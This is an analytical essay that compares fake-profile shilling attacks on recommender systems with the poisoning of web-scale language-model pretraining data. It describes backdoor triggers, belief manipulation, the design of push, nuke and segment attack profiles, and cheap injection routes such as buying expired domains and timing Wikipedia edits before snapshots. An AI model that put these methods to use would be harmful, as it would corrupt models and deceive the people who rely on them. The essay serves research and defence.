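# What fake-profile attacks on recommender systems tell us about poisoning web-scale pretraining data

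## How recommender systems and language models learn from strangers' data

A recommender system suggests films, books, songs or other items that a person may like, usually based on what other people have rated, bought or clicked on. A large language model is a program that produces text, and its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of which they copy from public web pages. Both kinds of system therefore learn from strangers, some of whom are dishonest. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied shilling attacks, in which someone opens fake accounts on a recommender system to change what it recommends to other people. The name comes from the shill, who poses as a satisfied customer. Research on the corresponding attack on language models, in which an outsider plants text on the web for developers to collect, is much more recent.

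Two decades of shilling research may help to estimate how easily an outsider could steer a model trained on the web. Such research is practical because a shilling experiment needs little more than a table of ratings. By contrast, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that most earlier poisoning research kept to the later, smaller stages of training. Meanwhile, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that state-adjacent propaganda is already in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their training data.

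### Collaborative filtering and fake profiles

Most shilling research concerns collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on the recorded ratings or behaviour of other users. Lam and Riedl (2004) explain in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* that the premise is that similar users have similar tastes, so you will probably like what people like you enjoyed. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how this works.

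| | Novel A | Novel B | Novel C | Novel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Alice has not read Novel D, so the system predicts her rating from those of people with similar tastes. It compares her row with each of the others, using only the books that both people have rated. A common measure of similarity is correlation, which ranges from 1, when two people's ratings rise and fall together, to −1, when they move in opposite directions. Alice's correlation with Ben is 0.996, with Dev 0.84 and with Carla −1. If the system uses the two nearest neighbours, Ben and Dev, it averages their ratings of 1 and 2, predicts 1.5, and leaves Novel D off Alice's list. Working systems use more neighbours and usually give the closer ones more weight. Some compare columns instead of rows to find books with similar patterns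 of ratings.

Suppose the publisher of Novel D opens an account, copies Alice's three ratings and gives Novel D a 5. The new account correlates perfectly with Alice and pushes Dev out of the top two, so the prediction rises to 3. A second identical account pushes Ben out as well, and the prediction becomes 5. Each account is a fake profile, an invented user whose ratings the attacker chooses in order to change what the system recommends to others. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) work through a larger case with seven genuine readers and five fake profiles. The fake profiles move the predicted rating of the attacker's book from one end of the scale to the other, and consulting three neighbours instead of one does not help. They concede that a real attacker is unlikely to know the genuine ratings so exactly.

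Raising an item in this way is called a push attack. A nuke attack uses the same means to get an item, typically a competitor's, recommended less often. Some attackers may instead aim to make all the recommendations bad so that customers leave. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, call this system degradation and name rival platforms as the likely culprits.

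Lam and Riedl also caution that a shilling attack should be judged by whether it changes what users see. A collaborative filtering system can predict a rating for any single item, or it can produce an ordered list of the items it predicts the user will like most. Customers mostly see the list, so an attack that changes the prediction for the 500th item achieves nothing if the user looks only at the top ten. Lam and Riedl's attacker adds new users and ratings but does not break into the server or bribe the staff. Someone who posts text on the open web is in much the same position.

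### Pretraining and poisoned documents

Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training a language model. It begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Other software extracts the main text from each page, leaving out menus, adverts and other page furniture. Most of the remaining work is discarding text. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an English corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl, starting with 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites cut that to 39.1 billion, and simple rules, such as excluding pages of 25 words or fewer, cut it to 34.2 billion. A small model then scored each page for writing quality, coherence, completeness and safety, and filtering on those scores left 23.2 billion. The last steps were removing near-copies and a final round of sampling.

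That leaves the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text on which developers first train the model. Nobody reads all of it, and in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider manual checking infeasible for datasets with billions of examples.

To train the model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model for which 5.9 trillion tokens were prepared for this stage, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected higher-quality and task-specific material, and then a stage on long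 documents.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is awkward to use. Post-training, which trains the model further on curated examples and feedback, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Developers often vet post-training data by hand, which makes it harder for an outsider to poison than web data.

A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker wrote or altered to change the trained model. One such change is a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger phrase is present. Zhang and colleagues built models that answered normally until the trigger appeared in the prompt and then produced gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves well without the trigger. Another change is belief manipulation, which has no trigger. The attacker wants the model to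 favour a claim or product whenever anyone asks about the topic, for example to call HP printers better than Epson printers, or the Yangtze longer than the Nile.

### What corresponds to what

| Recommender system | Language model |
|---|---|
| Fake profile | Poisoned document |
| Target item | Target phrase (backdoor) or target claim (belief manipulation) |
| Honest users' ratings | Clean text |
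| Recommendation list | Model output |

A push attack is much closer to belief manipulation than to a backdoor. The system recommends the pushed novel to customers who did nothing unusual, and the fake ratings have to outweigh honest ratings of the same book. Similarly, text praising HP has to compete with everything else on the web about printers. An attacker planting a backdoor can avoid this competition by picking a trigger phrase that no honest page contains. The most similar shilling attack is a push for an item that nobody has rated yet.

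Two measures distinguish these situations. The poison rate is the attacker's fraction of all the training data, and it means little unless the unit is given (profiles, ratings, documents or tokens). The local share is the attacker's fraction of the data relevant to the targeted item, phrase or question. In the table of novels, two fake profiles make up a third of the profiles but 40% of the ratings of Novel D. On the web, the two measures can differ enormously. Souly, Rando and colleagues implanted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). If the trigger appeared nowhere else, the local share was 100%.

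Lam and Riedl's caution about lists and predictions also applies to language models. Zhang and colleagues count belief manipulation as successful when the model gives a sentence favouring the target a higher probability than the same sentence favouring its rival. This measure is more like a predicted rating than a recommendation list. A model can give the sentence favouring HP a slightly higher probability and still hardly ever recommend an HP printer.

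The two attacks also share a mathematical form. Wang and colleagues write the recommender attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the operator trains the system on honest and fake data together, looking for the parameters that minimise its error. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the fake data that make the trained system best serve the attacker's goal. The same formulation describes the poisoning of a pretraining corpus if the recommender's error is replaced with the error in predicting the next token. This similarity is limited evidence of a special connection, since the formulation would fit almost anything that learns from data. *Data Leverage* (2020), which is about how the public might use its data to put pressure on technology companies, already extends data poisoning to any data-dependent technology, with recommenders among the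 examples.

Several other papers come close to this comparison, though none of them concerns pretraining on the web. Burke and colleagues noted in 2005 that a recommender that reads item descriptions is open to the same abuse as a search engine, where page authors plant misleading keywords. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) relates music listeners who coordinate their playlists to shillers, and mentions similar work on generative AI. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tests one framework on both recommenders and classifiers built from language models. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024), a language model serves as the recommender, and attackers gain exposure for an item by subtly rewriting its text.

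Research on poisoning recommender systems and research on poisoning language models have developed largely apart. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, study web-scale pretraining but take their analogy from bot networks and propaganda aimed at people. Among the surveys, Wang and colleagues gathered their papers with searches about recommendation, while the search terms in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cover only language models.

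### Where the comparison could fail

The most obvious difference is how easily injected data gets in. A recommender stores nearly every profile because it is meant to let the public change its behaviour. A web page has to survive collection and filtering, so an analysis of pretraining poisoning needs an inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection on a web page ends up in the final training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate it at about 0.13% for comments on web pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, retains 148 million of 3.44 billion entries, or about 4%.

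Such figures can overstate the obstacle, though, because much of what developers remove is duplication, and a page's content stays in the data when they delete its extra copies. After Li and colleagues removed exact copies, more than half of the remaining documents survived the later filters. A document's odds of surviving also vary between developers. Li and colleagues kept 87.3% of documents at the rule-based step, but would have kept 32.6% with the conventional settings for their rules.

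Profiles also have a fixed format and belong to an account. An operator can compare them as rows of numbers and look for rows that are suspiciously alike, or can make accounts harder to open. Lam and Riedl mention CAPTCHAs as a way to make attacks harder. Web text varies in length and style and often has no identifiable author, so methods for spotting fake profiles may be of little use on a text corpus.

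Recommenders and language models can also differ in how they learn. In the nearest-neighbour system above, a fake profile affects Alice's recommendations only if it ranks among her neighbours, and the operator can see exactly which profiles produced a recommendation. The operator of a language model has no such list, because every training document adjusts the same shared parameters. But many newer recommenders are also trained models, with parameters fitted to the data as a whole. Attacks on these systems should be better evidence about language models than the nearest-neighbour experiments of the early 2000s.

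Attacks on pretrained models are harder to adjust than attacks on recommenders, but also harder to undo. Recommenders take in new ratings continually, so a shiller can watch the results and adjust, while the operator can delete fake profiles once they are identified. A pretrained model stays fixed for months, so its attacker has to publish before the crawl and then wait, with no way to correct mistakes. Poisoned text is hard to remove after training, but Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only fix is too strong. Post-training, which has no equivalent in the simple recommender described here, may also weaken a backdoor.

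### When an analogy counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out a standard form for arguments by analogy. A source domain resembles a target domain in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is the recommender system and the target is the language model. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, and the known differences are called the negative analogy. Features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target are called the neutral analogy, and they include most findings about shilling (fake-profile) attacks.

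A list of similarities is not enough to support an argument by analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. His list does not connect any of these features to life. Paul Bartha's 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* proposes a stricter test, which Easwaran summarises in a review. The source domain must contain a known connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and that connection must have some potential to hold more widely. The two domains must also share at least one critical feature, meaning one on which the conclusion depends, and must not be known to differ in any critical feature. The case for expecting beta-blockers to work in people meets this test, because they change the heart rate of animals by blocking the receptors for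 adrenaline, and adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way.

By this standard, the fact that recommenders and language models both learn from strangers' data tells us about as little as the moons Thomas Reid cited in arguing for life on other planets. A better argument would start from a cause. Lam and Riedl expected items with few ratings to be easier to manipulate, because there are fewer honest ratings to offset a fake one. Even if experiments confirm this, extending it to language models would require evidence that a model is similarly vulnerable on subjects with little clean text. Even then, Bartha holds, an analogy can make a claim plausible and worth investigating but can never give it much support. Percentages measured on film ratings are not forecasts for a pretraining corpus, and where researchers have poisoned a language model directly, their measurements take precedence.

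The differences between recommender systems and language models need as much scrutiny as the similarities. For example, the text used to pretrain language models is filtered. Whether this invalidates the comparison depends on how often the filters remove an attacker's text compared with anyone else's.

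## How fake profiles move recommendations

A recommender stores almost every profile that anyone creates, so researchers studying fake-profile attacks could set aside how to get a profile into the system and measure its effect once there. Much of that effect depends on the profile's ratings of products the attacker does not care about. An account that gives one novel five stars and rates nothing else has no books in common with readers who haven't rated that novel, so the system has no basis for treating it as their neighbour.

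Attackers therefore rate other items alongside the target item. They give the target the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Some attackers also rate a few selected items, chosen for a purpose, such as bestsellers that many genuine users have rated. The rest of the profile consists of filler items, usually picked at random, which give it enough in common with genuine users. All other items stay unrated. The attacks below differ mainly in how they choose and rate the selected and filler items.

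### From a fake profile to a changed prediction

The simple system described earlier averaged the neighbours' ratings. Lam and Riedl attacked a more refined version, which the film site MovieLens had used for several years and which allows for the fact that some people rate more generously than others. It predicts user u's rating of item i as

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ w(u, v) · [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |w(u, v)|

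Here r̄(u) is the user's average rating, r(v, i) is neighbour v's rating of the item, and w(u, v) is the correlation between the two users. The sums run over the neighbours, the k most similar users among those who have rated item i. The system starts from the user's own average and adjusts it by how far similar users rated this item above or below their own averages.

In the invented ratings below, Dana has not seen Film T. The attacker knows nothing about her. He looked up the site's average ratings for the other four films (4.4, 4.1, 2.3 and 1.8), rounded them, and added a 5 for Film T.

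| | Film W | Film X | Film Y | Film Z | Film T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Erik | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Farah | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fake profile | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Before the attack, Dana's nearest neighbour is Erik, with a correlation of 0.85. Farah's correlation with Dana is −0.90, so the system ignores her. Erik's average rating is 2.8 and he gave Film T a 1, which is 1.8 below his average. Dana's average is 3, so a system that uses a single neighbour predicts that she would rate the film 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. The fake profile correlates with Dana at 0.95 and replaces Erik as her nearest neighbour. It gives Film T a 5, which is 1.6 above its average of 3.4, so the prediction becomes 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The attacker could do this without seeing any of Dana's ratings because her tastes are fairly close to the average.

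A single fake profile moves the prediction much less when the system uses 20 neighbours, as Lam and Riedl's did. If the other 19 all had Erik's ratings, the prediction would rise only from 1.2 to 1.4. With ten fake profiles among the 20, it would reach 3.0.

Careless profiles fail under this formula. If a fake user gives everything a 5, their average is also 5, so their rating of the target adds nothing to the prediction. Lam and Riedl's system also reduced correlations based on few shared items, multiplying them by n/50 for n items in common. A fake profile that shared ten films with Dana would keep only a fifth of its weight. Lam and Riedl avoided this by having their bots rate every film on the site.

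Item-based systems, the other common design, compare columns of the table instead of rows. To predict Dana's rating of Film T, such a system finds films whose pattern of ratings across all users resembles that of Film T. It then averages Dana's own ratings of those films, weighted by their similarity s to Film T:

p(u, i) = Σ s(i, j) · r(u, j) / Σ |s(i, j)|

This formula does not include a fake user's rating of Film T. The rating can affect Dana only by changing the similarities, and for most films, genuine users supplied most of the ratings behind those similarities. Burke and colleagues explain that an attacker can create an entire user profile but can only add to an item's profile.

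### What the attacker has to know

The earliest experiments assumed the attacker could copy genuine profiles from the database and change only the target item's rating. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect knowledge attack, and most later attacks require less knowledge.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | None | Same pattern as genuine profiles | The ratings database |
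| Random | None | Random, around the site's overall average | The overall average and spread of ratings |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, with the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular, plus the overall average |
| Favourite item | One user's favourites, with the top rating | Lowest rating | That user's tastes |
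| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, with the top rating | Lowest rating | What the group likes |

In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues distinguish the effort of gathering this knowledge from the effort of creating the profiles and entering the ratings. Software can do most of the creating and entering, but a site can limit how fast anyone builds profiles, so they consider a few short profiles much more practical than many long ones.

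The average attack requires an average rating for each filler item, but these averages are easy to find. Lam and Riedl point out that MovieLens displayed them and that the Internet Movie Database publishes them for films in general. Mobasher and colleagues add that an attacker targeting a user-based system can do just as well with averages for only a small subset of the items.

Hiding the average ratings would not help much either, because the bandwagon attack uses a bestseller list instead. A few items attract a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile that praises *The Da Vinci Code* has something in common with many readers' profiles. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) rates this attack nearly as effective as the average attack.

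Some nuke attacks need no knowledge. In the love/hate attack, each fake profile gives the target the lowest rating and a random set of filler items the highest, which puts the target almost four points below the profile's average. This works well for demoting an item on a user-based system. Reversing the ratings works poorly for promoting one.

### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Their 22 target films had between zero and 2,654 ratings each. The 24 experiments covered every combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two kinds of bot (random and average), two goals (push and nuke), and attacks of 25, 50 or 100 bots. Random bots drew their ratings for the other films from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched the full dataset.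 Average bots used each film's own mean instead. Every bot gave all 22 target films the top rating in a push attack and the bottom rating in a nuke attack.

Lam and Riedl based their measure of success on how far down a list people read. In 137,991 searches on MovieLens, the median user stopped within the first 40 films. They therefore measured the average number of target films that would appear in a user's top 40, splitting ties evenly. For example, if three films tied for the last two places and one of them was a target, it counted as two-thirds of an appearance. The table shows the push attacks with 25 and 100 bots.

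| Bots | User-based: change in predicted rating | User-based: change in top-40 appearances | Item-based: change in predicted rating | Item-based: change in top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random | +0.50 | +711% | +0.03 | +150% |
| 100 random | +0.83 | +1,649% | +0.07 | +229% |
| 25 average | +1.03 | +1,286% | +0.36 | +158% |
| 100 average | +1.30 | +1,918% | +0.47 | +117% |

The percentages start from a low base. Before the attack, the user-based system put an average of 0.57 target films in each top-40 list. Adding 25 average bots raised that to about 7.9, and adding 100 raised it to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. The item-based system started at 0.24, and even the most successful push attack left it below one target film per list. Lam and Riedl doubted that an attacker would find this gain worth the trouble.

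The 100 bots made up only 1.3% of the profiles but supplied about a quarter of all the ratings, because each one rated nearly every film. The first 25 bots caused most of the effect on the user-based system.

On the item-based system, predicted ratings were a poor guide to what users would see. A hundred random bots raised the predictions by less than a tenth of a point but more than tripled the targets' appearances. Increasing the number of average bots from 25 to 100 raised the predictions further but reduced the appearances. In one nuke attack, 100 random bots made the targets appear over four times as often instead of less often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why. Nuke attacks with average bots removed 75% of the targets' appearances on the user-based system and 71% on the item-based one. The sentence probabilities that Zhang and colleagues compared in poisoned language models could be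 just as poor a guide to the answers people get.

Lam and Riedl also checked whether an operator would notice the attacks. The usual measure of a recommender's quality is mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. No attack raised this error by more than 0.023 on the five-point scale. Some of these changes are as large as the differences researchers treat as significant when comparing algorithms, so Lam and Riedl left open whether a watchful operator might catch an attack this way. They conceded that other methods would have caught these particular bots easily, since hardly anyone rates thousands of films.

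### Are obscure items easier to push?

Lam and Riedl correctly predicted that films with few ratings would be the easiest to push, at least for 100 average bots on the user-based system. Among the target films, the number of ratings accounted for about 87% of the variation in how much a film's top-40 appearances changed (r² = 0.874). They had also expected disagreement among users about a film to help the attacker, but it was unrelated to the outcome. They concluded that new items are especially at risk, because a new item has few ratings and its producer has the most to gain from pushing it.

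This may be because the prediction formula uses only neighbours who have rated the film. If a film has 17 genuine ratings, real users can fill at most 17 of the 20 places, so bots can fill the rest even if Dana has many better matches among users who never saw the film. For a film with 2,654 ratings, the bots have to outrank many genuine candidates. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a film's popularity was a poor guide to how far its *predicted rating* moved. When Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours instead of 20, the system was slightly easier to attack overall.

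On the item-based system, a target film's popularity made no clear difference to how often it appeared in recommendations. How well people already liked the film was closely related to the change in its predicted rating (r² of 0.853), but not to how often it appeared.

The case for expecting the same of language models on obscure subjects is weaker because the pattern appeared with one of the two algorithms, on 22 films, and probably came from a rule about who can be a neighbour. A language model has no such rule, so a similar weakness would need a different cause.

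### How segment attacks defeat item-based systems

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based systems. The following year, a group at DePaul University showed that the advantage of these systems depended on the type of attack.

Fake profiles can change the similarities between items, which an item-based system uses to make predictions. In a worked example from Burke and colleagues, an attacker, Eve, knows which books a reader called Alice likes. Eve's fake profiles give Eve's book the same rating as Alice's favourites and vary the ratings of the books Alice dislikes. This raises the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's best-liked book from −0.78 to 0.77, so an item-based system uses Alice's high rating of her favourite to predict that she will like Eve's book.

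This is the favourite item attack, and it is impractical because the attacker needs a new set of profiles for each victim. Mobasher and colleagues aimed at a group of readers instead. A children's fantasy novelist cannot find out what each customer likes, but can safely assume that many potential buyers enjoy Harry Potter, and has little to gain from having the book recommended to readers of gardening books. In the segment attack, the fake profiles therefore give top ratings to the target item and to a few well-known items that the group likes. The attack worked best when the profiles gave every filler item a 1.

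The fillers get low ratings because the system subtracts each user's average from that user's ratings before it compares items. It then treats two items as similar if the same people rate both above their own averages. A fake profile with a 5 for the target, 5s for three horror films and 1s for 50 fillers has an average of 1.3, so the target and the horror films are all 3.7 points above it. The similarity formula multiplies the two items' deviations, so this profile adds 13.7 to the numerator for the target and each horror film. An average bot that gives the target a 5 and a horror film a 4, with an overall average of 3.6, adds 1.4 × 0.4, or 0.56. One segment profile therefore adds about as much to the numerator as 24 average bots, though extreme ratings also increase the formula's denominator, which offsets some of this.

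Mobasher and colleagues tried the attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The segment consisted of users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They attacked 50 films and averaged the results over 50 of these horror fans. They confirmed the findings with a second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films.

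Williams and colleagues ran the same test and found that a 1% attack, about ten fake profiles on this dataset, raised the item-based system's predictions for horror fans by 0.6 points. A rise of 1.4 points would lift an average film to the top of the scale, so 0.6 is a large bias for so few accounts. The user-based system's predictions rose even more. The effect across all users was unremarkable, which may suit the attacker, since people who dislike horror films are the most likely to complain about being offered one.

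Mobasher and colleagues also measured the hit ratio, the proportion of users whose recommendation lists include the target. They published the results only as charts, with very different scales. For the average and bandwagon attacks on the item-based system, the hit-ratio axis ends at about 3%, even though the chart includes lists of up to 50 films. For horror fans after a 1% segment attack, the axis ends at 60%. The two charts involve different test users, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the segment attack's advantage, but Mobasher and colleagues concluded that no attack they had previously tried on item-based systems had a bigger impact.

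They then loosened the definition of the segment to test how precisely an attacker must target it. The attack most affected people who had liked three of the five horror films, followed by those who had liked two and those who had liked one. The effect was already strong for people who had liked two. The DePaul group concluded in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) that both user-based and item-based algorithms are highly vulnerable to specific attacks.

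A system's resistance to known attacks is little evidence that it will resist the next one. Item-based filtering looked safe for about a year, and the attack that then beat it required less knowledge than the average attack, which had failed. Language models that withstand the first few poisoning methods researchers try may also be vulnerable to later ones.

### Attacks computed by optimisation

People designed the attacks described so far by reasoning about neighbours. Later researchers used computers to search for the most effective fake profiles, often against systems that do not use neighbours. The usual target is matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the products, and training adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings.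 Fake users have their own lists, but their ratings also change the numbers for the items they rate, and every genuine user's predictions depend on those numbers.

The previous section described the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let F be the fake ratings, θ*(F) the parameters that the system learns when F is in its training data, and A a score for how well the trained system serves the attacker, such as the target's average predicted rating. The attacker wants to know how A changes with each fake rating:

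dA/dF = (∂A/∂θ) · (dθ*/dF)

The first factor is easy to calculate for a known model. The second is harder because it describes how slightly different fake ratings would change the outcome of training, and retraining the system for every possible change would take far too long. But training stops at a point where small changes in the parameters no longer reduce the error, and the attacker can use this condition to estimate the second factor without retraining. The attacker then adjusts each fake rating slightly in the direction that raises A, and repeats the process.

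*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) applied gradients of this kind to matrix factorisation and made the fake users mimic normal behaviour to avoid detection. It assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the learning system. That assumption suits a study of the worst case, but such an attacker knows far more than a bestseller list would reveal.

Influence functions also avoid retraining. They estimate how the trained parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more. In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues used them to identify the genuine users whose data most affect the recommendations, and then optimised the fake profiles using only those users' ratings.

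Both methods require a model that the attacker can differentiate. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, does not. In PoisonRec, also from 2020, the program injects fake behaviour, observes how often the recommender shows the target, and adjusts its strategy to gain more exposure. The attacker doesn't need to know the recommender's algorithm but does need regular feedback. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* that such feedback is rarely available in practice. Someone poisoning a pretraining corpus gets even less feedback.

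Other researchers tried to make fake profiles look real. They trained two neural networks against each other, one to generate profiles and one to tell them apart from genuine ones, until the generated profiles were convincing. Some of these methods start with a real user's profile and alter it. Gu and colleagues object that this again relies on the site's internal data, since the networks have to learn from genuine users' ratings. Attacks have also spread to more kinds of recommender. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) cites attacks on recommenders that predict a user's next action from a sequence and on others that use a graph of facts about the items.

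The early papers are an unreliable guide to how much optimisation adds to the simple attacks. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found two faults in most of them. These papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, so their results revealed little about what a realistic attacker could do. They also solved the optimisation problem imprecisely, and an exact solution did considerably more damage.

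The first of these faults makes attacks look easier than they are, and the second makes them look less harmful. Tang and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who designs fake users on his own model and hopes they will also work on the real system. How well this works depends on how similar the two systems are. Someone poisoning a pretraining corpus would face the same difficulty. He could test the attack on a small open model, but the developer's data, filters and training methods would all differ from his.

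### Fake users simulated by language models

Gu and colleagues returned to attackers with little knowledge and used a language model to play the fake users. The attacker supplies the target product's title and category. The language model (GPT-4o-mini in their experiments) infers the age, occupation, interests and rating habits of someone who would love the product. A second query checks that this invented person would want it, and another selects a varied set of fake users from the candidates. Each fake user then browses the items that the recommender displays, chooses some that suit its character, and rates them, using its earlier ratings as a guide. The language model's general knowledge about products and people replaces the statistics that an average attack needs.

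The experiments used Amazon ratings of books, car products and pet supplies, with fake users added equal to 5% of the real ones. One recommender used matrix factorisation and the other used a neural version of it. The table shows the proportion of users whose top ten recommendations included the target item, alongside the result for whichever simple attack did best.

| Recommender | Products | Simulated users | Best simple attack |
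|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Books | 18.9% | 18.9% (segment) |
| Matrix factorisation | Car products | 6.2% | 3.2% (segment) |
| Matrix factorisation | Pet supplies | 9.3% | 11.6% (segment) |
| Neural | Books | 5.5% | 4.4% (average, with popular fillers) |
| Neural | Car products | 2.3% | 1.4% (mixture) |
| Neural | Pet supplies | 18.9% | 15.8% (mixture) |

Gu and colleagues describe their method as consistently stronger than existing low-knowledge attacks, but these figures only partly support that claim. Their method nearly doubled the best result from a simple attack in one case, tied in another and lost in a third. They also lacked suitable data for the segment attack, so they built it from generally popular items instead of items that a particular group likes. That made it closer to a bandwagon attack with low-rated filler items, and a proper segment attack might have done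 better. They left out the attacks that need internal data, so their results do not show how simulated users compare with optimised profiles.

The attacks were also large relative to the dataset. An attack equal to five per cent of the book users added about 172 fake profiles, while the average book had about 12 ratings. On a typical target, the fake ratings would outnumber the honest ones by roughly fifteen to one. With that advantage, it is not surprising that crude methods worked almost as well as sophisticated ones, and we can learn little from the results about pushing an item that thousands of people have already rated.

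The attack is more relevant to language models when the recommender also used the text of reviews. The fake users then reviewed other products in terms that also suited the target. In one example, the target is a large computer monitor and the fake user reviews a game controller. The first draft praises the controller's tactile feedback and portable design. The revised version also calls it a peripheral device and describes the experience as deeply immersive, two features it shares with the monitor. These additions are meant to make the system treat people who engage with the controller as potential buyers of the monitor.

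On books, with one of the two review-reading systems, this attack put the target in the top ten for only 1.12% of users. The best simple attack, which used reviews that a language model had written without any such aim, reached 0.74%. When Gu and colleagues removed the reviews and kept only the simulated users' ratings, the figure fell from 1.12% to 0.72%. When they kept the reviews but left out the references to the target's features, it was 0.78%. Most of the benefit of writing reviews therefore came from those references.

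## How injected text gets from a web page into a training corpus

Unlike a fake profile, a hostile paragraph on the web must pass through several steps before it becomes training data. The attacker needs a page that will display it. A crawler must then save that page, the extraction software must keep the paragraph, and the filters must let the page through.

For years, most papers on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, then measured the damage. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues examined how an attacker could get hostile data into a web-scale dataset in practice, and found two cheap ways to do it.

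### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many image datasets are lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million captions with the web addresses of images, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone who buys such a domain can choose which images later downloaders receive, although the captions in the list stay the same.

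Carlini and colleagues worked out how much of each dataset came from domains that had expired, and how much of it an attacker could control for $1,000. The table shows some of their results.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
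| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older URL lists contain the most expired domains, but new ones contain some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired by the time it came out. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each dataset, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Swapping a thousand images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They checked two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

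Text corpora are less exposed to this trick. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so the new owner of a domain can affect only later crawls.

Wikipedia is a more direct route to a language model. It forbids crawling of the live site, so developers use the snapshots it regularly publishes. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, though roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when the software copied it. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could enter the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They did not edit any articles, and acknowledged that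 IP bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well below these totals.

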